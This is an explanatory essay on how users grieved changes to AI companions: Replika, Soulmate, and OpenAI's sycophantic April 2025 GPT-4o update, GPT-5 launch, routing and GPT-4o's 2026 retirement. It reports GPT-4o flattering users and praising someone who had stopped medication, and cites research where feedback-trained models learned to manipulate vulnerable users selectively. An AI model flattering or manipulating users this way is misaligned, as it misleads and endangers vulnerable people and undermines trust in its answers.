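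Participants in the experiment learned that they could restore the old version as soon as they learned of the update, whereas Replika users waited seven weeks for that option and did not know it would come. Most participants thought of their companion as a friend and did not pay for it. They also spent only a few minutes imagining a rejection that Replika users had lived with, so their scores may be too low for someone like Butterworth. But the scenario described the coldness so bluntly that it practically prompted people to say they would be upset. The experiment supports the idea that an early offer to restore the old version reduces distress, but it can't show how much Luka's late offer did.

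In the fifth study, the team asked whether an improvement could cause grief too. This time 302 companion-app users imagined one of three updates. The first changed nothing. The second made the companion better at understanding language and staying on topic. The third, inspired by the film *Her*, let it talk to more than 8,000 other users and be deeply in love with over 600 of them at once. Participants agreed that both of the last two made the companion technically more capable. Their average scores out of 100 were:

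| What the update did | Identity discontinuity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Improved the companion's grasp of language | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| Let the companion love hundreds of others at once | 57.2 | 40.0 |

De Freitas and colleagues take this to mean that users mind damage to the relationship, whether or not the product has technically improved. The middle row also raises a difficulty for their explanation. Better language skills made the companion seem 27 points less like the same one but raised mourning by fewer than 8 points. People can evidently feel that a chatbot has changed without being very sad about it.

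Rejection may explain much of the grief instead. The researchers compare the users' experience to a divorce, in which an intimate partner suddenly rejects someone. But people grieving a divorce usually know that their former spouse is still the same person. The cold companion in the fourth study had both changed and rejected the user, so that experiment can't separate the two causes. The companion with 600 other loves had not rejected anyone, but many people would call it unfaithful. Separating the two causes would require testing one companion that becomes cold for an understandable reason and another that becomes a different character while staying just as affectionate.

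Why users grieve would matter to a company planning an update. An equally affectionate new version might upset few of them if they grieve mainly because they feel rejected. But if they grieve because the old character is gone, an affectionate replacement will not be enough, and its affection might even seem like an impostor's.

### What users said they had lost

Researchers who read users' accounts closely found objections that a mourning score does not measure. Hanson and Bolthouse (2024) took part of the title of their article on the Reddit debate from a user's complaint that Replika without erotic roleplay was like Grand Theft Auto without guns or cars, meaning that the product no longer served its purpose. *I tell him everything that I do*, by Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, summarises other reactions from the same literature. Users, particularly those from marginalised groups, said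 erotic roleplay met emotional and sexual needs. Some blamed wider legal and cultural hostility to adult content, and some suspected Luka of manipulating them. Ciriello and colleagues (2024) treated the episode as a conflict between what users expected, what the company decided and what was ethical.

No single remedy would satisfy everyone with objections like these. A customer who bought an erotic product might accept a refund or a rival app, and someone who saw the change as censorship would want a different policy. None of these would do much for a person who wanted a particular companion back.

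The sense of betrayal lasted well beyond February 2023. In May 2024, Henriksen and colleagues collected recent Replika posts and the most popular ones from 2023, and analysed 111 of them with more than 4,400 comments. When updates or bugs made the chatbot behave unexpectedly, users described feeling betrayed or abandoned, much as they might by a real companion. Some people worry about such changes before they happen. Researchers at Surrey and Cardiff analysed 1,131 Replika posts and surveyed 610 American adults who had used companion apps, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"*. Those who thought the company had more control over their companion felt more vulnerable in the relationship, while those who found their companion warm and caring tended to feel better and less vulnerable.

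The loss most like a bereavement came in 2023, when the companion app Soulmate shut down. Users learned that the app was in trouble a few days before they lost access, so they had time to say goodbye, and the communication researcher Jaime Banks had time to ask them about the shutdown. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports that one user, whom the reporter calls Mike, told her, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life."

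Banks (2024) analysed written answers from 58 users, who variously understood what was happening as the deletion of software, a companion's departure, or its death, whether literal or metaphorical. Many tried to recreate their companion on another platform, according to Do and colleagues' summary of the study. These users had also volunteered to take part, and the most attached were probably the most willing to. But unlike the participants in the imagined scenarios, they were describing a loss as it happened.

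Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied such endings across several companion communities. Users' reactions depended partly on how final they thought the change was and whether they believed they could do anything about it. That fits the experiment in which people mourned less when they could go back to the old version, and it may also help explain what Soulmate's users did. Replika users could campaign for Luka to restore the old version, because Luka still had it. Soulmate's users had no company left to persuade, so they moved what they could of their companions (a name, a personality and some shared history) to a different model and tried to continue from there.

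## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

### A long weekend in April

Two years after Replika's users complained that their chatbot had turned cold, ChatGPT's users complained that theirs praised them too much. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). He admitted almost at once that the model still "glazes too much", slang for praising someone excessively.

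Users soon posted examples. When one asked about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick", ChatGPT called the idea "not just smart — it's genius" (Willison, 2025). According to the title of the user's Reddit post, it also recommended investing $30,000. Another user begged the chatbot to stop when it praised them for having said "something deep as hell without flinching" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying case. When a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

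People post the most extreme replies they get, so these examples don't show how often the model behaved this way. But OpenAI did not dispute that the model flattered users. In its second account of the episode, on 2 May, it wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it started the rollback. Free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday morning, and Altman said paying users would follow later that day. OpenAI published its first, shorter account of the episode the same day.

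The rollback removed the most blatant flattery but left a milder form in place. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic.

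### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

OpenAI develops many small changes to a model separately, tests each one, and combines the promising ones into a single update. The April update combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

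OpenAI describes one change more specifically than the others, an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had a sensible reason to add this signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes as a whole weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not said what the primary signal measures or how much weight either signal had.

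It is also unclear how new this use of ratings was. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the first account, mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second account calls them an "additional" signal. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had collected ratings for a couple of years but had apparently not used them this way before. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are blunter than either account, reporting that the teams that investigated found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. OpenAI is less sure how much ChatGPT's memory feature contributed.

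Before release, OpenAI tested the new model with sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results were generally good, but none of these tests was designed to track sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec instructed models to avoid it. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests were mostly designed to detect harm that a malicious user might do with the model, so they would not have flagged excessive praise given to a well-meaning user.

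OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of people on the existing one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons of two answers, and how people use the product. Several candidates reached this stage, including one known as HH, which became the April update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

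Experienced model designers at OpenAI spend time talking to each new version, in what the company calls "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, some of them said that this version's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said the new version, HH, felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

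Both versions could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review. The employees may also remember their warnings as clearer than they were, since by November everyone knew the update had been withdrawn. Either way, some people at OpenAI had noticed a problem that did not appear in the numbers.

OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call". The decision was understandable, because a handful of designers had misgivings while a larger group of users seemed happy, and a company that always sided with its designers would impose their taste on everyone else. But good ratings could not settle the designers' worry, because people give good ratings to a model that flatters them successfully. OpenAI lacked a test that could tell a useful answer from a pleasing one.

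OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking launches over personality problems, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update properly because it expected users to notice little difference. In its first account, OpenAI also said it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight and offer several default personalities, since no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

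At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

### How a reward weight can favour flattery

An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this kind of damage. Suppose a model can answer a question candidly or flatteringly. The main reward signal, which measures quality, gives the candid answer 0.70 and the flattering one 0.60. A second signal, which predicts users' approval, gives them 0.60 and 0.85. Training adds the two together after multiplying approval by a weight, *w*:

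total reward = main score + *w* × approval score

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 + 0.18 = 0.88 | 0.60 + 0.255 = 0.855 | Candid |
| 0.4 | 0.70 + 0.24 = 0.94 | 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00 | 0.60 + 0.425 = 1.025 | Flattering |

The candid answer leads by 0.10 on quality and trails by 0.25 on approval, so the two answers have equal total scores when *w* is 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 0.4. Above that, training makes the flattering answer more likely, even though the candid answer still scores 0.10 higher on the main signal.

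In the same example, two changes can each pass a test and still cause trouble together. With the weight on approval at 0.3, the candid answer wins. But if a better memory lets the model flatter people more personally, and this raises the flattering answer's approval score from 0.85 to 0.95, its total becomes 0.885, just above the candid answer's 0.88. Neither the better memory nor the 0.3 weight would have changed the winner on its own. This may or may not be what happened to GPT-4o, but it fits OpenAI's statement that the changes looked fine individually.

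A real model answers millions of different questions, and raising the weight would make some answers flattering well before others. A company that checked only a few kinds of question could easily miss the change.

Meta has published an experiment of this kind with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply. The weights were 0, 0.1 and 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live trial, the version with a weight of 0.1 got 9.7 per cent more Love reactions than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 got 28 per cent more. Their helpfulness scores, from a separate model trained on expert judgements, fell by 4 and 16 per cent.

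The team noticed that the chatbots had become more "positive and bubbly". Because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, the version with the highest weight had also learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every reply. The number of hearts rose, but some of the conversations clearly got worse.

Meta did not measure sycophancy, so its experiment is evidence about rewarding approval in general. The gains were also small in absolute terms. Users put a heart on about one message in a thousand, so a 28 per cent increase raised the number of hearts per million messages from about 1,000 to 1,280. A company that trains on such reactions is learning from a tiny and probably unusual share of the messages people read.

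Researchers had warned about this before the April update. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained on ratings from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Real users may be harder to read than simulated ones, but if a model can do this at all, a good average rating may hide serious harm to a few people.

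### Why users liked the update in trials and then objected

HH, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, won its trials with ChatGPT users, but users were mocking it within days of its release. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a flattering model more, which supports the usual explanation that people enjoy flattery. That explains why the trials went well but makes the protest harder to understand.

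The trial users may not have liked the flattery. They were comparing whole versions of the model, and HH differed from its predecessor in several ways. Someone who came back more often might have valued its memory or its help with maths and put up with the compliments. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) gives this idea some support, since people in its studies rated a strongly flattering chatbot no higher than an ordinary one. However, the ordinary one already agreed with users a great deal, and so did GG. OpenAI could have checked by running a trial of HH against an otherwise identical version trained without the new ratings signal, but it has not published such a trial.

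OpenAI's first account emphasized that the company had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A compliment that is pleasant at first may become irritating with repetition. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found something similar for warmth. About 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, with some versions made friendlier and others more distant. On the first day, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points.

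However, the lead shrank over a month without disappearing, and ChatGPT's users revolted in a weekend. Flattery may also wear off more slowly than friendliness. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which people felt increasingly understood by a chatbot that affirmed their views. And if Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources are right that trial users came back to HH more often, OpenAI's trial measured more than reactions to single replies. Some heavy users may have tired of the new version by Saturday, since they can read twenty compliments in an afternoon, but gradual weariness among everyone else can't explain such a fast reaction.

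The people who liked HH and the people who complained may also have been mostly different people. The results of an A/B test are averages. If, hypothetically, 70 per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had preferred the new version, it would have won easily, but 150 million people would still have preferred the old one. OpenAI has not said how large its trial was or by how much HH won. But people do differ on this. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the affirming one, and the rest chose one that was neutral or that challenged them.

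The protesters were probably not typical either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's "most vocal users". People who discuss new models on X and Reddit tend to know more about chatbots than most people do, and are probably quicker to suspect that a chatbot praises everyone.

A third possibility is that flattery works until people notice it. Someone in the trial who was told that their business plan was brilliant had no particular reason to doubt it. After the release, the same person could go online and see that ChatGPT had praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick just as highly. Users also began testing ChatGPT with deliberately bad ideas. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Once people have seen a few replies like that, the same praise for their own ideas means much less to them.

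Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude fit this explanation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up than average, even where they seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of what Claude told them. The share was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice, or accepted its judgement, in ways they often went on to regret. For example, some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then felt that it did not sound like them.

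This suggests that people approve of a harmful answer as long as they don't recognise it as harmful. But the users with regrets had often suffered a consequence, such as a quarrel or a rejection, and might have given a thumbs-down for that reason alone. The researchers also identified regret from what people wrote in the conversations they rated, so low ratings are to be expected. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply.

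The published evidence therefore counts against gradual weariness as the main cause of the April protest, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right. More than one may be true. For example, a sceptical minority could have disliked HH from the start and then shown everyone else what to look for.

OpenAI may have the records to tell whether users changed their minds about HH, since it had ratings from people in the trial and was monitoring user feedback over the weekend of the release. If the same people rated HH well until the screenshots spread and badly afterwards, they probably liked the flattery until they noticed it. If their ratings were divided throughout, the protest came from people who had disliked HH from the start but whose low ratings were hidden in the average.

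## From GPT-5's launch to GPT-4o's retirement, August 2025 to 2026

### What OpenAI removed on 7 August 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which it had changed and then changed back in April. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had by then been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any model since the original one.

On 7 August, GPT-5 became the default, and GPT-4o disappeared from the menu along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and several others. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Once an account received GPT-5, its owner could no longer use the older models, and conversations begun with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5. Paying customers could still select GPT-5's slower reasoning version, and developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

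OpenAI wanted to remove the model menu. Willison thought the menu had been notoriously bad, because many people never touched it and stayed on a model more than a year old without seeing what newer ones could do. GPT-5's router would now select a model for them. This helped people who had GPT-4o only because it was the default, but overrode the choice of anyone who had picked it on purpose.

OpenAI does not seem to have expected users to mourn GPT-4o. Wu reports that the company asked the model to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Yet there had been a warning that same week. On 2 August, about 200 people held a funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3, a family of Anthropic models, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Anthropic had at least given its users two months' notice before shutting off access.

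### What OpenAI said about GPT-5's tone

OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis and subtler follow-up questions. To reduce flattery, OpenAI scored the model's answers in typical ChatGPT conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training.

OpenAI tested the models for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages likely to draw out a bad answer. According to the system card, the most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described this as a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent.

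OpenAI had chosen the messages to provoke flattery, so the result does not show that GPT-4o flattered people in one of every seven everyday replies. For ordinary conversations, the system card gives only relative changes from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so it is unclear how noticeable the change was. A 69 per cent fall from ten sycophantic replies in every hundred would leave about three, but the same fall from one in a hundred would be hard for anyone to notice.

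OpenAI also ran these tests itself, and it did not say whether the scorer was different from the one used in training. A model trained on a score will usually do well on that score, even if users would not find it less flattering. Still, the fixed messages and the live trial both showed large differences in the same direction. The comparisons used the then-current version of GPT-4o, not the one that OpenAI had withdrawn in April. By OpenAI's measure, the model that people were about to ask for was much more sycophantic than its replacement.

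In its launch announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can sometimes make users less satisfied. It said that GPT-5's other improvements kept conversations good, but did not say whether people in the trials preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o.

OpenAI added four optional personalities, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, for users who wanted a different manner. They were at first available only in text chats, and OpenAI said all four met its internal standard on sycophancy. Listener was presumably for people who wanted support, but GPT-4o was gone before users had time to find out whether Listener suited them.

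### How GPT-4o came back for paying users

Complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit almost immediately. Platformer reported that some people had lost a working routine or suspected that the router was sending them to cheaper models, while others felt they had lost someone. One user accused OpenAI of "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" in a post that received 10,000 upvotes.

Some of the anger had a technical cause. In a post on Friday 8 August, which Willison reproduced, Altman wrote that the router had broken down for part of the launch day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Anyone who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o that Thursday may have been using GPT-5 while it was malfunctioning. This would not explain why people missed GPT-4o's manner in particular, but it makes the first day's complaints a poor guide to what users thought of GPT-5 when it worked.

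OpenAI's staff held a question-and-answer session on Reddit, where the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint. Shortly before noon in California on Friday, Altman replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He said OpenAI would bring the model back for subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, and would decide how long to keep it by watching how much they used it. Willison quoted the promise that Friday, although Platformer dates it to Sunday. The model reappeared over the weekend, behind an option to show legacy models, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*.

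On 12 August Altman announced that GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paying users. That included companies and universities as well as individual subscribers, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Another setting restored o3 and GPT-4.1. Only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use GPT-4.5, because it "costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models. Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever retired GPT-4o.

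ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and most of the concessions did nothing for those on the free plan. Even free users who had talked to GPT-4o every night now had to subscribe to keep using it. Luka had restored the old Replika based on when users had joined, whereas OpenAI restored GPT-4o based on whether they paid, which had more to do with the cost of running the model than with how much users had lost.

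Altman wrote on X that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies. He also called it a mistake to have suddenly withdrawn models that users "depended on in their workflows". In this apology, he addressed the disruption to users' work, but not what OpenAI owes a person who has lost a confidant, or whether the company should want ChatGPT to serve as one.

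OpenAI did worry about harmful attachment. In a post published shortly before the launch and quoted by Willison, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes fallen "short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It planned to have ChatGPT help people think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of simply answering them. It had also just added a warning about overuse. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison summarised, said that a chatbot should be more careful with such questions, but that people who already rely on it for advice can be hurt when that help suddenly goes away.

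### A warmer GPT-5

OpenAI also tried to make GPT-5 more likeable. Altman said its next update should feel warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*. The qualifier in brackets matters because some customers had just fought to get GPT-4o back. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI also acknowledged it needed to let each user adjust the personality more.

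OpenAI released the update on 15 August. According to Dataconomy, the company said that people had found GPT-5 too formal and would now notice "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question" or "Great start". OpenAI said that this was not flattery and that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

Both phrases are praise, however, and not every question or start deserves it. A chatbot that says "Good question" to everyone is slightly flattering most of them. Agreeing with false claims is a more serious fault, and OpenAI's tests may well have been accurate in finding that the update did not make GPT-5 do this more. But users who had disliked GPT-4o's compliments in April had some reason to object again.

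OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o had directly shaped the personality of its next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and how they helped with creative ideas. Users could choose a base style such as Friendly and separately adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

OpenAI still kept changing the default tone. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant, its model for quick everyday answers, more conversational. Less than three weeks later, on 10 February, it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In March it cut back on unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, and then on teasing phrases like "You'll never believe…". Each change was reasonable on its own, but users looking for a stable replacement for GPT-4o had no fixed personality to get used to.

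### Emotional conversations go to another model

After GPT-4o returned, users who selected it could still be switched to another model. According to Wu, OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that its router could pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that this could happen mid-chat when the conversation turned to "sensitive and emotional topics".

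A user might talk to GPT-4o for half an hour about a short story, mention that the story was about their late mother, and get the next reply from a different model while the menu still showed GPT-4o. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but people who did not know about the router had no reason to ask.

Users had chosen GPT-4o largely for its manner, which many of them valued most when they were upset. People who used it for comfort now lost it whenever they needed comfort, though those who used it for recipes were unaffected. They were also paying for it. In August Altman had promised to make it clearer which model was answering, but the change seemed to make it less clear.

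OpenAI's reason was safety. It had already said that GPT-4o could miss signs of delusion, and it judged that its reasoning models handled such conversations better. Someone in a crisis may also struggle to choose the right model. If the router wrongly switches models during a chat about grief, the user gets an unwanted change of tone, which is much less harmful than leaving a suicidal person with a model that agrees too readily.

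How far this argument holds depends on which conversations the router redirects. OpenAI's release notes give signs of acute distress as their example, whereas Turley spoke of emotional topics in general. Overriding a customer's choice is easier to justify when the customer may be in danger than when an adult is grieving a parent and has deliberately picked the model they find kindest. OpenAI did not let users see the router's criteria for redirecting a conversation.

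On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better. It also began sending conversations that showed signs of distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a model that does not reason step by step, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI said GPT-5 Instant now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model and answered faster. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

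The same month, while it was making its models sound friendlier, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec on respecting users' ties to the real world. The section discourages language that could isolate users or make them rely on the chatbot emotionally, even when they see it as a companion.

OpenAI's relations with GPT-4o's supporters got worse in November. A member of its technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", and later deleted the post. This was one employee's opinion, but Wu notes that supporters took such remarks as evidence of the company's attitude towards them.

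### The lawsuits and the accounts of benefit

By then OpenAI was facing lawsuits over GPT-4o. On 26 August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy had sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to their son's suicide. On 6 November the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had killed themselves. The claims include wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence. These details come from 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, an entry in a Japanese catalogue of corporate cases that relies on an Associated Press report.

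The seven suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was studying the complaints. The catalogue lists all eight suits as ongoing, and it is recent enough to include another that eight American states brought on 14 October 2026, accusing OpenAI of harming children and deceiving their parents.

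These are allegations, and the plaintiffs have the difficult task of proving both that OpenAI knew of the danger before the release and that the chatbot's replies made a difference to what happened. The misgivings among employees that Hill and Valentino-DeVries uncovered concerned the April 2025 update, almost a year after GPT-4o's launch, so they do not establish what the company knew when it launched the model. People already in despair may talk to a chatbot more than others do, so someone's heavy use of ChatGPT before their death does not show that it contributed. Transcripts in which the model encouraged a particular plan would be much stronger evidence.

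Journalists had found related problems outside the courts. The Wall Street Journal analysed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online since May 2023 and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. The New York Times examined 300 hours of ChatGPT conversation with a man who briefly thought he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read part of the conversation thought the man had been having a manic episode with psychotic features. According to Platformer's summary of both investigations, ChatGPT gave no sign of noticing anything wrong.

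Dozens in 96,000 is a small fraction of one per cent. That share can't be applied to ChatGPT as a whole, because people choose which conversations to post and the Journal's sample begins a year before GPT-4o's release. But with 700 million weekly users, even a very rare failure would affect many people.

OpenAI's own figures do not settle how harmful GPT-4o was either. Wu reports that the company named lower levels of "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Yet OpenAI had said in the GPT-5 system card that emotional dependency was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare, and that the company was still working on reliable tests. In October, OpenAI reported that an update to ChatGPT's default model had reduced poor responses to distress, a category that includes emotional reliance, by 65 to 80 per cent. GPT-5 was already the default by then, so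 the figure compares two versions of GPT-5.

Many users said that GPT-4o had helped them. One wrote in the "bait-and-switch" post that it had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Another user, whom Willison quotes, relied on it for creative collaboration, roleplay and emotional nuance, and said that GPT-5's differences affected their ability to work. La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026) describes people who credited the model with getting them through emotional crises or giving them a sense of purpose, and writers and artists who said they could no longer create as they had before.

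These accounts deserve about as much caution as the lawsuits, for similar reasons. A person who recovered from depression while talking to GPT-4o might have recovered anyway, or might have got the same help from a more candid model. People can also feel better after a conversation that is bad for them. But it would be odd to dismiss every report of benefit as a symptom of dependence, because other people could check some of them, such as a claim that a chatbot helped someone finish a novel.

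Both sets of accounts can be true. A model that accepts whatever a person tells it may comfort someone who is ashamed of being depressed, but may do serious harm to someone who believes the radio is sending them messages. Removing the model protects the second person but deprives the first of that comfort. OpenAI tried to avoid choosing between them through routing, which could work well only if the router could tell the two apart from a few lines of text.

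### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It would also retire GPT-4.1, two smaller models and the original GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o six months earlier, on the same day.

OpenAI gave a specific explanation for retiring GPT-4o. It said it had restored the model in August because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. According to OpenAI, the newer models now had better personalities and gave users more control over them. It said almost everyone had moved to GPT-5.2, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. OpenAI acknowledged that some users would find the loss frustrating.

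The figure of 0.1 per cent could mean several hundred thousand people for a service with 700 million weekly users, even though fewer use ChatGPT on a given day than in a given week. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so its share among those who could was higher. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of paying users. The figure also leaves out anyone who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week. Users also had to select GPT-4o, while GPT-5.2 was the default.

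Even 2 per cent is a small minority, given that the model had been available to every subscriber for six months. The figure is good evidence that most people were content to move on or did not care enough to change a setting. It does not show how much the remaining users cared, and OpenAI did not claim that it did.

*OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) mentions the wrongful-death suits, along with the usage figure, as part of OpenAI's reasoning, but the company's announcement does not refer to the suits. They would have given OpenAI a strong motive both to withdraw the model and to avoid giving the suits as a reason, since admitting it might have helped the plaintiffs. But low use and the cost of running an old model are enough to explain the decision, and OpenAI retired several other models that day that had caused no such trouble.

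Users got 15 days' notice. That was better than in August, when they had none, and it gave them time to save conversations or say goodbye. It is doubtful that this was the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised. After the August launch, Platformer had argued that people deserved at least several months. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, until 3 April, nine weeks after the announcement.

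On 17 February, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest" from the API, although it had said that the retirement brought no changes there. This version had followed the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and it was the one that mattered most to many supporters. According to Wu, the newest GPT-4o still on the API is a fixed copy from November 2024, so API customers today get an earlier version than the one people were talking to in 2025.

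More than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep the model, and some subscribers cancelled. One woman told the BBC that she was in tears over the "death" of Barry, her AI husband. In China, where people can reach ChatGPT only by getting round a national block, users organised online and reportedly wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald. In February, La Opinión suggested that OpenAI might soon reverse its decision, as it had in August. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) described the retirement as probably permanent, and the model has not returned so far.

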